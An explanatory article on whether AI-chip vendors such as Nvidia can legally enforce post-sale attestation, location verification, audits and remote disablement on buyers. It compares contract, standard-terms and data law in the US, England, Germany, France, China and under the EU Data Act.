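# Can chip vendors enforce conditions on AI hardware after it is sold? Attestation, audits and remote disablement in different legal systems

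## The conditions attached to AI chips and the law that governs them

AI chips, also called accelerators or GPUs (graphics processing units), are the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. The United States restricts their export, above all to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. Vendors normally have little control over a chip once they have sold it, which has led to interest in conditions that continue after the sale. These would require whoever holds the chip to prove where it is and how it is used, let auditors in, and accept that someone may disable it remotely. Whether a court would uphold such conditions depends on the country, the field of law and who has the chip by then.

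On 30 November 2026, Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the AI chip market, announced that it will require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The software runs on the customer's servers and reports to a service that Nvidia operates. It lets the customer verify the identity and location of its chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The company will also continue its own checks at customers' sites after delivery.

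A year earlier, all this was voluntary. When Nvidia first described the software in December 2025, it called it an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for keeping expensive machines in good working order. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that smugglers would not opt in. Nvidia applied pressure before it made anything compulsory. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia already had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the November announcement came just before Nvidia's chief executive was due to face Congress over reports that the company's best chips had reached China.

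According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the tool was optional for these companies and is now a condition of purchase. The article notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to a company that declines. The last omission matters most here. Before a sale, Nvidia can refuse to ship, so buyers will agree to a great deal. A sales executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that if promising to install the software helped to get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". After the sale, the buyer owns the chips, and the vendor has only the buyer's promise and whatever it built into the hardware.

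### Attestation and location

An attestation is a signed report from a chip about itself. The manufacturer places a secret key inside each chip, where the owner should not be able to read it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. A valid signature can't be made without the secret key, so anyone with the public key can check that a report came from that chip.

In Nvidia's description of Fleet Intelligence, the customer installs a small program called an agent on each server. The agent requests measurements of the chip's current state, which the chip signs. The agent sends the signed measurements to an Nvidia service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia generated when it built the chip's firmware (the low-level software the hardware needs to run). The service returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

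Passing attestation shows only that a genuine chip holding a particular key was running untampered firmware when it signed. It does not show which building or country the chip is in, or who is renting it. Attestation works on only two generations of Nvidia chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The software also monitors older chips, and Nvidia's figure of 100,000 does not separate the chips that can sign from those that cannot.

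Locating a chip requires a further measurement. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the company's software roughly estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and is about as accurate as other internet services (The Standard, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the compulsory version in similar terms. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explained the principle before Nvidia built the product. A server "pings" the chip, and the time until the reply arrives gives a maximum distance.

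Suppose a server in Frankfurt sends a chip a fresh random number and receives it back, signed, 4 milliseconds later. The signal had to travel both ways, so it spent at most 2 milliseconds on each leg. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The chip is therefore no more than 400 kilometres away:

maximum distance = signal speed × delay ÷ 2 = 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 km

A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in air, 300 kilometres per millisecond, in case part of the route is a radio link, and would accept the looser limit of 600 kilometres. Either figure rules out Malaysia, because Kuala Lumpur is about 10,000 kilometres from Frankfurt and a reply from there through fibre would take at least 100 milliseconds.

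A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little, because a congested line or a busy server also causes delay. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance. If a contract makes failing a location check a breach, an honest buyer with a poor connection could be in breach without having moved the chip.

Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported by Voltgrid News. That is precise enough to tell Germany from Malaysia, but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart. A chip's location also doesn't show whether a customer in a third country is renting it over the internet. A well-resourced adversary might make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not, for instance by extracting its key and putting a machine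 that holds a copy close to the server. CNAS warned that commercial security features do not usually withstand a capable attacker with physical access to the hardware, which whoever runs the data centre has.

Cheaper ways to locate a chip are less reliable. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, says that a virtual private network can easily defeat a check of the chip's internet address. The draft's alternative, a cryptographic proof of location rooted in the hardware, is still a proposal.

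### Audits

An audit is the condition that needs the least technology. The vendor's shipping records list the serial numbers of the chips it sold. The auditor takes that list to the data centre, reads the serial numbers from the equipment or its software, and checks whether any chips are missing.

It matters that the list comes from the vendor, because a sample taken from the racks would include only chips that are still there and could not reveal missing ones. If a fifth of the chips are gone and the auditor picks 20 serial numbers at random from the vendor's invoice, the chance that all 20 chips are still there is 0.8^20, or about 1%.

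Fleet Intelligence does part of this work remotely. It keeps an inventory of machines, and since version 1.5, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* documentation, customers can request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature shows that the report is authentic but not that it is complete, because the customer decides which machines to enrol. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the customer installs the agent on a machine and registers it with a token. The inventory can also contain errors. The release notes for version 1.3 mention a fix for duplicate serial numbers on one chip model, a bug that is minor in a maintenance tool but would be more serious if the inventory were used as evidence of a breach of contract.

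Physical visits are also limited, because they only show what is in place that day. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The serial numbers would have matched during the inspection. Audits and attestation therefore work better together, since regular signed reports cover the weeks between visits and visits can find machines that nobody enrolled.

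### Remote disablement

The third condition is the furthest from current products, though many chips already have one ingredient, a firmware check at startup. The manufacturer stores a public key in the hardware, and the chip uses it to test the firmware's signature. If the signature is wrong, the chip will not run. The check is meant to keep out tampered software, but whoever controls the signing key also decides what firmware the chip can run. They could sign a version that stops working on command or one that needs permission renewed periodically.

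A chip already running properly signed firmware will normally keep running it, and an owner who expects the vendor to disable the chip can decline updates or unplug the network cable. A disabling function that works against an unwilling owner therefore has to be in the chip before delivery.

CNAS found in 2024 that some firms already sold "operating licenses" that let them deactivate certain chip features remotely. The think tank also described an AI accelerator that would throttle or stop entirely once it had used up its licence, but only as a proposal (discussed under expiring certificates). Nvidia rejects the idea, saying in a statement reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers would find and use them. Its Fleet Intelligence agent is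 consistent with that position. Nvidia says the agent is read-only and changes nothing on the machine. If a check fails, the failure appears on a dashboard and the chip keeps computing.

Attestation is already in use and is about to become compulsory for some buyers. Delay-based location checks exist in a rough form, and audits need no new technology. A general off switch for AI chips is still mostly a design, judging by the largest vendor's public statements.

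### The legal terms

A chip may be capable of something that its vendor has no legal right to make it do. The vendor's rights depend on a few concepts that American, English, German and Chinese law all have in some form.

Ownership is the fullest right anyone can have in a thing. The owner of a chip may use it, lend it, sell it or destroy it, and may keep other people away from it. Possession is physical control, and the possessor is often not the owner. For example, when a cloud company keeps its chips in a hosting firm's building, the cloud company owns them and the host possesses them.

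A contract is a set of promises that a court will enforce. It generally binds only the parties who made it, a rule that English and American lawyers call privity. If the buyer breaks a promise, the vendor can ask a court for compensation or sometimes for an order that the buyer keep it. The breach does not by itself entitle the vendor to take the chip back.

A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise infringe the licensor's rights. The buyer of a chip owns the hardware, but the vendor usually keeps the copyright in the firmware and drivers, without which the hardware is of little use. The vendor can therefore sell the hardware outright and only license the software.

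A vendor that leases out its chips gives the customer possession for a limited time in return for rent, but still owns them. This makes conditions far easier to justify, because the vendor is setting rules for its own property.

A security interest is a creditor's right to take and sell specified property if a debt goes unpaid. Banks use it to lend against chips, as they do with aircraft. The form varies by country. In Germany, the borrower commonly transfers formal ownership of the equipment to the lender and keeps using it, so the buyer named on the invoice may not be the formal owner of the chips.

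A private condition binds a buyer because the buyer agreed to it. The buyer could have refused, and the vendor has a claim if the buyer breaks the condition. A state order rests on legislation, so it can bind people who agreed to nothing, and breaking it may mean a fine or prison. Nvidia's requirement combines elements of both, since a company imposes it and the records are for a government's audits. It also arrived alongside a new Commerce Department rule on remote access to chips and the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location verification a legal duty. The same signed report can therefore rest on a contract, a statute or both, and its legal basis determines who must provide it and to whom.

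### One sale, four parties

In a hypothetical sale, a vendor in California sells 10,000 accelerators to a German cloud company for $30,000 each, or $300 million in total. The buyer pays, the chips arrive in Germany, and ownership passes. The vendor's terms contain three post-sale conditions, meaning duties or restrictions that are supposed to continue after that point. Every chip must produce an attestation once a month, the vendor may audit the buyer on ten days' notice, and the vendor may disable the chips remotely if the buyer breaches the terms. These chips can be switched off remotely, while Nvidia says its own cannot.

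The buyer then borrows $200 million against the chips, or $20,000 for each one. It resells 2,000 of them to a company in Malaysia without passing on the vendor's terms, and the monthly reports from those chips stop. The vendor, in California, cannot tell whether the cause is a fault, a cut cable or smuggling. Soon afterwards the German buyer becomes insolvent, with the vendor's conditions broken and the loan unpaid.

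| Party | What it has | What it promised the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor (California) | The contract, and the technical means to disable all 10,000 chips | (it wrote the terms) |
| Buyer (Germany), insolvent | 8,000 chips | Attestation, audits and acceptance of remote disablement |
| Lender | A $200 million loan with the chips as security | Nothing |
| Reseller's customer (Malaysia) | 2,000 chips | Nothing |

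Only one of the three parties facing the vendor agreed to its conditions, and that party has run out of money. The off switch works regardless of whether anyone agreed to the conditions or is solvent. The 8,000 chips still in Germany are worth $240 million at the original price, enough to repay the lender and leave $40 million for other creditors, but they are worth close to nothing if the vendor disables them.

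## What a contract can require of the first buyer

Only the German buyer dealt with the vendor, so the vendor's contractual rights depend on what that buyer agreed to and when. In the simplest case, both companies sign a document that sets out all the conditions before the vendor ships the chips. By default, courts in the United States, England and Germany treat a company as agreeing to what it signs, even if nobody at the company read it.

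The law that governs the sale is less obvious. The United States and Germany have both joined the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG), a treaty whose common sales law applies automatically between companies in different member countries unless they exclude it. Choosing "the law of California" usually does not exclude it, because the treaty is part of the law there. Vendors therefore tend to exclude it by name, as Nvidia does in its *Software License Agreement* (2026), which is under Delaware law. An American sale outside the treaty falls under the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute whose sales rules nearly every state has adopted. The United Kingdom has not joined the treaty, and English courts apply their own law.

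### Terms that arrive after the order

Many sales begin with a purchase order instead of a signed contract. Nvidia states in its product documentation that, unless it has an individual agreement with the buyer, it sells on standard terms supplied "at the time of order acknowledgement". By then the buyer has already sent an order, which may include the buyer's own terms and not mention attestation.

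Under section 2-207 of the UCC, which McGraw Hill's *Appendix IV* reprints, such an acknowledgement can still complete the contract. Between merchants, the vendor's extra terms become part of the contract unless the buyer objects, the order ruled them out in advance, or they "materially alter" it. A duty to report on equipment for years would probably be a material alteration. A careful vendor would therefore accept the order only on condition that the buyer agrees to the vendor's terms. But if the buyer never agrees and the vendor ships anyway, the contract consists of the terms on which both sides' documents agree, plus the code's default rules, none of which requires attestation.

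When buyer and seller each send their own terms, English courts often favour the terms sent last before the other side performed. They also expect clear notice of unusually burdensome terms. In *Interfoto v Stiletto* (1989), a picture library sent an advertising agency 47 photographic transparencies with a delivery note that set a late fee of £5 per transparency per day. The agency forgot about them and received a bill for £3,783. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce the fee because the library had not done enough to draw attention to it, and allowed £3.50 per transparency per week instead. A charge per chip for every missed attestation could meet the same objection if it appeared only in small print.

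In Germany, a business can usually incorporate its standard terms into a contract with another business by referring to them, if the other business could reasonably obtain a copy. Where the two sides' terms conflict, German courts generally drop the conflicting parts and apply the statute. The courts are stricter about incorporation under the UN sales convention (CISG). Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2001 that a seller must send the text of its terms or otherwise make it available, and that the buyer has no duty to ask for it. A condition that the seller only referred to could therefore bind a German buyer under domestic law but not under the CISG.

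Terms that first appear when someone installs the product are weaker still. The leading American case in their favour is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), reproduced in Open Casebook's *OIL Casebook Topic IX*. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a telephone database on discs, found a licence on his screen that barred commercial use, and resold the data anyway. A federal appeals court enforced the licence because he could have read it and returned the discs for a refund. Five years earlier, in *Step-Saver v. Wyse*, another federal appeals court had refused to enforce a licence printed on a software box, because the companies had already made their deal through orders and invoices.

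A large chip sale is closer to *Step-Saver* than to *ProCD*, where the buyer's freedom to return the product was central. A cloud company that has installed 10,000 chips and borrowed against them cannot easily send them back. Nvidia treats deploying its software after seeing the terms as acceptance, and its licence covers automated installation across a whole fleet, so a script could "accept" terms for thousands of machines. That may well bind the buyer as to the software. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) found that American courts generally enforce terms that a user has to click to accept. But if the hardware sale was already complete, the installation screen is at most an offer to change the terms of that sale.

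### Adding a tracking duty later

Suppose the original contract had no tracking condition, and a year after delivery the vendor emails its customers telling them to enrol their chips within 60 days. A buyer that ignores the email has generally not agreed to do so. It already owns the chips and has no reason to reply.

If the buyer agrees, the UCC, the CISG and German law all allow the change even if the vendor gives nothing in return. English law normally requires the vendor to give something for the new promise ("consideration"), such as extra support or a discount. Many contracts also require changes to be in writing. *Modification, Rescission and Waiver* (New York State Senate, 2025), part of New York's version of the UCC, recognises such clauses and, since June 2026, has expressly covered electronic records.

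A vendor might instead reserve the power to change the terms without the buyer's agreement. Nvidia's *Terms of Sale* (2025) for its online marketplace provide for supplementary terms that Nvidia may specify "from time to time". A court would be reluctant to read those words as consent to whatever duties Nvidia later imposes on hardware the customer already owns, and the rules on standard terms make that reading even less likely.

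The vendor's main leverage is its ability to refuse the buyer further sales. A neocloud needs the next generation of chips, along with support and perhaps official partner status. Nvidia's *AI Product Agreement* also allows Nvidia to require existing customers that offer its AI software with hardware as a cloud service to join an Nvidia programme. Tom's Hardware reported that partner status in Southeast Asia depended on monitoring. If membership of the programme did too, a company might have to enrol chips it bought years earlier.

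Consent given under this sort of pressure is usually valid. In *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), a travel agent sold almost nothing but flights to and from Pakistan, and the airline was the only one flying those routes directly. The airline refused to offer a new contract unless the agent gave up claims for unpaid commission. The agent signed because it could not survive otherwise, and later tried to undo the deal. The UK Supreme Court rejected its claim of duress and, JD Supra reports, called the airline's conduct "hard-nosed commercial negotiation".

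American law puts more weight on the reason for the demand. Under the official comment to the UCC, reproduced in Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, a party cannot extort a contract change "without legitimate commercial reason". A chip vendor has a good reason, because US exporters must look into "red flags" before a sale and may not deliberately avoid learning about them (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). An order for more chips from a customer that already has 2,000 chips not reporting is an obvious red flag.

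The vendor's position is much worse if it withholds something it already owes. Refusing to deliver chips under an existing order, or to provide updates during a paid support period, would normally breach the contract, and an agreement obtained by threatening a breach is easier to undo. Pressure also works only on a buyer that wants something from the vendor. The German buyer is insolvent and won't order more chips, and a smuggler may already have all the chips it needs.

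### What competition law allows

American antitrust law generally lets even a dominant company choose its customers, but courts are warier when it agrees to deal only on certain conditions. Henderson and Lemley point out that a right to refuse service altogether doesn't justify every condition placed on providing it, especially one that restricts competition. Requiring a buyer to disclose where a chip is doesn't obviously restrict competition, whereas requiring a cloud company to keep rival accelerators out of its data centre would.

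EU law restricts dominant companies more. In *United Brands* (1978), the Court of Justice held that a dominant banana supplier could not cut off a long-standing distributor whose orders were normal, even though the distributor had promoted a competitor's bananas. A dominant supplier may protect its legitimate interests, but only by proportionate means. German law places similar duties on suppliers that are not dominant if a particular customer depends on them.

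A vendor could probably justify refusing new chips to a customer that won't show where its existing ones are. It would have more trouble justifying a demand for the names of the customer's tenants, particularly if the vendor also rents out computing power and competes for those tenants. Withholding security updates from existing chips is riskier than refusing to sell new chips, because it exposes the tenants as well. Each vendor has to decide alone, since competing chipmakers that agreed to boycott the same buyers would face the stricter rules on collusion.

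### What an attestation clause needs

In the example, the buyer agreed to monthly attestation before the sale. Since a missing report may have an innocent cause, the clause needs a notice procedure and time to fix the problem. Nvidia allows 30 days for most curable breaches of its software licence. With monthly reports and the same 30 days, a smuggler who moved a chip just after one report would have about 60 days before the vendor could treat the missing report as an uncured breach.

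The clause also has to limit what the vendor collects. Besides a chip's identity, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence displays processor use, power, temperature and details of the network and disks, and it keeps the data for 365 days by default, according to the Nvidia user guide. A month of processor-use data could reveal when a tenant began a large training run. If the purpose is export compliance, the contract can require only identity, firmware and location data and leave the maintenance data optional.

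Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop firmware for delay-based location checks and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The highest server estimate comes to $125 per chip per year when spread over the 100,000 chips that Nvidia says it monitors. The buyer still has to install the agent and keep it working.

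Most of this data concerns machines, but account names, email addresses and some network addresses can identify people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would then require a lawful basis for collecting the data and safeguards for sending it to California. Nvidia's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) covers personal data in content that customers upload, a description that does not clearly fit readings that an agent sends automatically. The buyer also needs to check its promises to its own tenants, because agreeing to attestation does not release it from a duty of secrecy it already owes them.

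If the buyer refuses to install the agent, the vendor has a claim for breach but no right to log in and install it. The contract can give the vendor the right to audit a buyer who refuses, which is another way to find out whether the chips are still there.

### What an audit clause needs

Audits are more intrusive, and the notice period is harder to set. Ten days' notice lets an honest buyer arrange access and protect its tenants' data, but it also gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment in which prosecutors alleged that smugglers filled a site with non-working replica servers carrying copied serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors switch the equipment on and check the identity of whoever shows them around.

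They also compare alternatives to a visit. Their proposals are for export enforcement, but a vendor could write most of them into a contract. The first two ratings in each row below are theirs.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access required | What the buyer would have to promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Entry, records and staff time |
| Video walkthrough directed by the auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | A live tour, with racks opened on request |
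| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | Delivery of chosen chips, for example within 24 to 48 hours |
| Delay-based location check | High | Not invasive | Chips kept online and able to reply |

Return requests are unusual, but they may suit a contract well. The auditor names a few serial numbers, and the buyer must quickly send those chips to a nearby office. Data centres already replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips in which about 0.45% a year needed physical replacement. The vendor could lend substitutes while it checked the originals.

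A buyer can promise access only to places it controls. If its chips are in another company's building, it also needs the host's permission. An independent auditor can reduce the risk to tenants by reporting only serial numbers and discrepancies. The contract should also specify whether the vendor may pass the audit results to the US government. Nvidia's software licence lets a party disclose confidential information in response to a valid court or government order, which does not obviously cover voluntary disclosure.

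Software companies have audited customers for decades, and the audit clause in Nvidia's software agreement is typical. Nvidia may audit a customer once a year, or more often after finding a breach, and the customer must keep records until three years after the agreement ends. The customer pays the auditor's reasonable costs if it underpaid by more than 5% or broke the terms in some other material way. A cloud company would want to add a notice period, which the clause lacks.

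Disputes about such clauses tend to be about their scope. In 2015 the food company Mars sued Oracle in California, complaining that Oracle's auditors wanted information about servers that did not run its software. Oracle argued that virtualisation software could move Oracle's programs onto those servers. Mars dropped the case within months, so no court decided how far the audit right went. In *SAP v Diageo* (2017), where SAP claimed more than £54 million, the English High Court held that people who reached SAP's system through another company's apps were using SAP's software, and that Diageo, a drinks company, needed further licences for them.

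Both disputes suggest that a chip contract should define exactly which machines and records an auditor may see. But software vendors have an advantage over chip vendors. A software customer that refuses an audit may lose its licence, and it then infringes copyright if it keeps using the program. A chip buyer that refuses an audit keeps its chips, even if the vendor ends the licence for its separate software. Software vendors can also usually calculate their losses from a price list.

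### Putting a price on silence

The German buyer has stopped sending reports for the 2,000 chips it resold. Damages for breach of contract compensate the vendor for its own loss, which is hard to identify because the vendor was paid $60 million for those chips. If they reach China, the harm is to American security, and the US government is not a party to the contract. The vendor can claim reasonable investigation costs, and perhaps lost business if it can prove that the breach caused it. It may also have no fine to recover from the buyer, since Avellar and Grunewald note that a vendor is not normally liable for resales unless it knew that the reseller intended to divert the chips.

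A vendor's own contract terms can reduce its claim further. Nvidia's software licence excludes lost profits and caps most claims at what Nvidia received for the relevant products in the previous 12 months. The exceptions include unpaid fees and breaches of the licence restrictions, but not a refusal to allow an audit. A chip vendor that copied this wording would therefore limit what it could recover from a buyer that refused an audit.

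The obvious solution is to agree on a sum in advance. Suppose the contract sets $1,000 per chip for each monthly report still missing after a 30-day warning. If the 2,000 chips miss six reports, the buyer owes:

2,000 × $1,000 × 6 = $12 million

Under this clause, the buyer would owe a fifth of the chips' original price. A harsher clause might require the full $30,000 per chip after a single missed report, or $60 million for the same 2,000 chips. If a network fault stopped all 10,000 chips from reporting for a month, the buyer would owe $300 million under the harsher clause.

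England is probably the best of these places to defend the $1,000 charge. Since *Cavendish v Makdessi* and *ParkingEye v Beavis*, decided together in 2015, an agreed sum is an unenforceable penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in performance. In *ParkingEye*, the Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who overstayed in a free car park, although the operator had lost nothing. A chip vendor has a legitimate interest in knowing where its products are and in keeping its government's trust. The $30,000 charge is much harder to defend because it is the same for a broken cable as for smuggling.

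Under the general UCC rule, damages fixed in the contract must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual harm and the difficulty of proving loss. That difficulty helps the vendor, but a buyer will argue that the vendor had no loss to prove. California law is more favourable to the vendor because the buyer has to show that the clause was unreasonable when the parties made the contract.

German law allows contract penalties meant to pressure a party to perform, though normally only if that party was at fault. Courts can reduce an excessive penalty, but not one that a merchant promised in the course of business. This favours a vendor that negotiated the clause individually, but if the clause is in the vendor's standard terms, a court can strike it out completely under the fairness rules. The CISG has no rule on penalties, so the national law that otherwise applies governs them.

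### Ordering the buyer to perform

The vendor may want the reports more than money. English and American courts order performance only when damages are inadequate, and it is easy to argue that they are when the loss has no clear price. English judges also dislike orders that need constant supervision. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll* (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket stay open for the rest of its lease. A monthly signed report is easier to supervise, because a court can easily check whether it arrived.

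German courts ordinarily order the buyer to perform the contract, and the vendor does not have to show that damages are inadequate. If the buyer ignores an order to do something that only it can do, which probably includes attestation, each fine is at most €25,000, roughly the price of one chip. If it ignores an order to tolerate something, such as an auditor's visit, the maximum is €250,000. The court can also order detention in both cases. An audit right may therefore be easier to enforce in Germany than a duty to attest.

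A court could order the German buyer to produce reports from the 8,000 chips it still controls and, if the audit clause covers sales records, to disclose who bought the others. Ordering it to produce reports from the chips it no longer controls would be useless.

Termination is of little use to a vendor that has already delivered the chips and been paid. In England and the United States, termination generally ends future duties, including attestation unless the contract preserves it, and the buyer keeps the chips. Under the CISG, a seller can undo the sale if the breach is serious enough, but both sides must then return what they received. The vendor would get back 8,000 used chips and owe the buyer $300 million, less any allowance for use and for the missing chips.

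## Limits on standard terms and the protection of consumers

The vendor can sue on a clause only if the clause is valid, and a clause can be invalid even if the buyer signed the contract. A large seller writes its terms once and uses them for every customer. Few customers read them and fewer can change them, so a seller loses little business by making them harsh. Lehmann and Ungerer, in *Save the ‘Mittelstand’* (2017), argue that courts should review standard terms to correct this market failure and leave unequal bargaining power to competition law. Most countries review consumer contracts closely, but they differ widely in how they treat contracts between businesses.

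### Terms between businesses

Germany is the strictest of the countries considered here. Section 305 of its Civil Code defines standard terms as terms that one party drafts for many contracts and presents to the other. Under section 307, such a term is void if it unreasonably disadvantages the other party, contrary to good faith. A court compares the term with the rule that would apply without it. The default rules for a sale require the seller to hand over the goods and transfer ownership, and the buyer to pay, but do not require either party to send the other regular reports.

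Sections 308 and 309 list 24 kinds of term that are void against consumers. They don't apply directly between businesses, but Lehmann and Ungerer explain that courts must consider nearly all of them under section 310 and allow for commercial customs. In 2007, the Federal Court of Justice held that a clause in a used-car contract that would have been void against a consumer was also invalid against a business buyer (von Engelhardt's *Voidability Standard Terms and Conditions for Consumer also Invalid in B2B*). A year later, the court applied a precedent about residential tenants to relieve a tailor of a duty to pay a fixed share of his shop's renovation costs.

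Lehmann and Ungerer suspect that the tailor would have lost if he had been a big company. If so, a cloud company that spends $300 million on chips might lose too. But later in 2017 the same court struck down banks' standard handling fees on business loans, reasoning that experienced businesses also need protection from one-sided drafting.

German courts generally strike out an excessive clause entirely rather than narrowing it, and the ordinary statutory rules fill the gap. If a clause allows the vendor to disable chips for "any breach" and a court finds that too broad, the vendor can't rely on the clause even in a case of smuggling, and has no statutory right to disable the chips instead.

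This may change for large companies. Germany's 2025 coalition agreement includes a plan to relax the review of standard terms between them, according to CMS's *Reform of law on general terms and conditions for large corporations*. The plan would cover listed companies and those that meet two of three thresholds: €25 million in assets, €50 million in revenue and 250 employees. The German buyer easily meets the asset threshold, so it would need to meet only one of the other two.

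Between businesses, England's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 mainly covers terms that exclude or limit a company's own liability, or allow it to perform very differently from what the customer reasonably expected. When a company contracts on its standard terms, any terms of these kinds must be reasonable. A buyer's duty to send reports is neither kind of term. The disablement clause is more open to challenge, because English law implies a promise that the seller won't disturb the buyer's possession of the goods, and the Act prevents sellers from excluding that promise in domestic sales.

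Article 1171 of the French Civil Code lets courts disregard a non-negotiable term in an adhesion contract (one whose terms one party fixed in advance) if the term creates a "significant imbalance" between the parties' rights and duties. The rule protects businesses as well as consumers. However, a one-sided term isn't automatically unbalanced. In 2022 France's highest civil court accepted a clause in an equipment lease that let only the lessor end the contract for breach, because the parties had different kinds of obligations. A chip vendor could similarly argue that only the vendor needs reports because the buyer doesn't answer to American export authorities.

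In the United States, a court can refuse to enforce a term that was "unconscionable" when the parties made the contract. Courts usually look for both an unfair bargaining process and an unreasonably harsh result, though in California strong evidence of one can make up for weak evidence of the other. Businesses seldom win with this argument. An exception is *A&M Produce v. FMC* (1982), in which a California farming company bought a tomato-sorting machine under a form contract that excluded warranties and liability for lost profits. The court refused to enforce the exclusions, partly because the company had no real chance to negotiate them. A cloud company with its own lawyers would find it harder to persuade a court that it had no such chance, even if the chip vendor dominates the market.

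The wording of Chinese law is close to that of German law. Under articles 496 and 497 of the Civil Code, a company that supplies standard terms must draw attention to those that seriously affect the other party. A term is void if it unreasonably increases the other party's liability or restricts its main rights, or if it excludes those rights. Using a chip is presumably one of the buyer's main rights. The Supreme People's Court added in 2023 that a tick box or pop-up window alone does not prove that a company drew attention to a term, which would be a problem for a vendor that relies on an installation screen.

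If each country's law governed the sale, the three clauses would probably fare as follows:

| Governing law | Monthly attestation | Audit on ten days' notice | Disablement for any breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Valid if limited to what export compliance needs | Valid if it protects tenants' secrets | Probably void |
| England | Largely outside the 1977 Act | Largely outside the 1977 Act | Open to challenge |
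| France | Valid with a good reason | Valid with a good reason | At risk |
| United States | Valid | Valid | Probably not unconscionable |
| China | Valid if the vendor drew attention to it | Valid if the vendor drew attention to it | At risk |

Real negotiation improves the vendor's chances in every system. In Germany, it exempts only the negotiated clause from review, and the vendor must have been seriously willing to change that clause. Having the buyer initial each page does not count as negotiation. WBS.LEGAL, a German law firm, explains for consumer contracts that being able to sign a term does not mean being able to influence its content. English courts look at the whole deal, and substantial changes can mean that the vendor is no longer dealing on its standard terms. French and Chinese law exempt terms that the parties really negotiated, and in America negotiation removes most of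 the buyer's grounds for arguing that the process was unfair. A vendor should therefore keep the drafts that show what it offered to change.

The vendor can also choose a more lenient law. Because the sale crosses a border, a German court would normally respect a clause choosing Californian law, and section 307 would not then apply. Choosing English law would work too, since the main controls in the 1977 Act don't apply to international sales of goods or to contracts that English law governs only because the parties chose it. A German subsidiary selling to a German customer has much less freedom, because the parties cannot use a foreign law to escape Germany's mandatory rules if everything else about the deal is German.

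### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act (*Regulation (EU) 2023/2854*) is harder to avoid. Article 13 covers contract terms about data access, data use, and remedies for breaching data-related duties. If one business unilaterally imposes an unfair term of this kind on another, the term is not binding, and the parties can't agree to exclude this rule. It is less clear whether they can avoid the rule by choosing the law of a non-EU country.

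The test is more lenient than Germany's. A term is unfair if it "grossly deviates from good commercial practice" and is contrary to good faith. *Unfair contractual terms*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two lists that make this more specific: a blacklist of terms that are always unfair and a greylist of terms that are presumed unfair unless the company that imposed them shows otherwise.

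The blacklist bars a company from giving itself the exclusive right to decide whether data meets the contract's requirements. A contract that made a pass or fail result from Nvidia's attestation service final would therefore be at risk. The buyer needs a way to contest a fail, for example before an independent expert.

The greylist includes terms that allow a company to use the other party's data in ways that significantly harm that party's legitimate interests, especially if the data is commercially sensitive. This could cover readings of processor use that reveal a tenant's training runs, but probably not a serial number and firmware version. The list also includes terms that prevent a business from getting a copy of data it generated.

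A term counts as unilaterally imposed only if the buyer tried to negotiate it and could not influence it. The vendor has to prove that it did not impose the term, but a buyer that signed without objecting has little basis for challenging it. German law does not require the buyer to have tried to negotiate.

On the wording of article 13, the three chip conditions fare differently:

- An attestation clause falls under it, because it concerns access to data.
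- An audit clause falls under it where it lets the auditor copy digital records, but not where it only lets the auditor into the building.
- A disablement clause falls under it if the vendor can use it to punish missing reports, since that is a remedy for breaching a data-related duty. Disablement for non-payment or a forbidden resale is outside it.

A term that reflects mandatory EU law can't be unfair under article 13. The article has no equivalent exemption for American law, so a vendor can't defend a clause simply by showing that US export rules require it.

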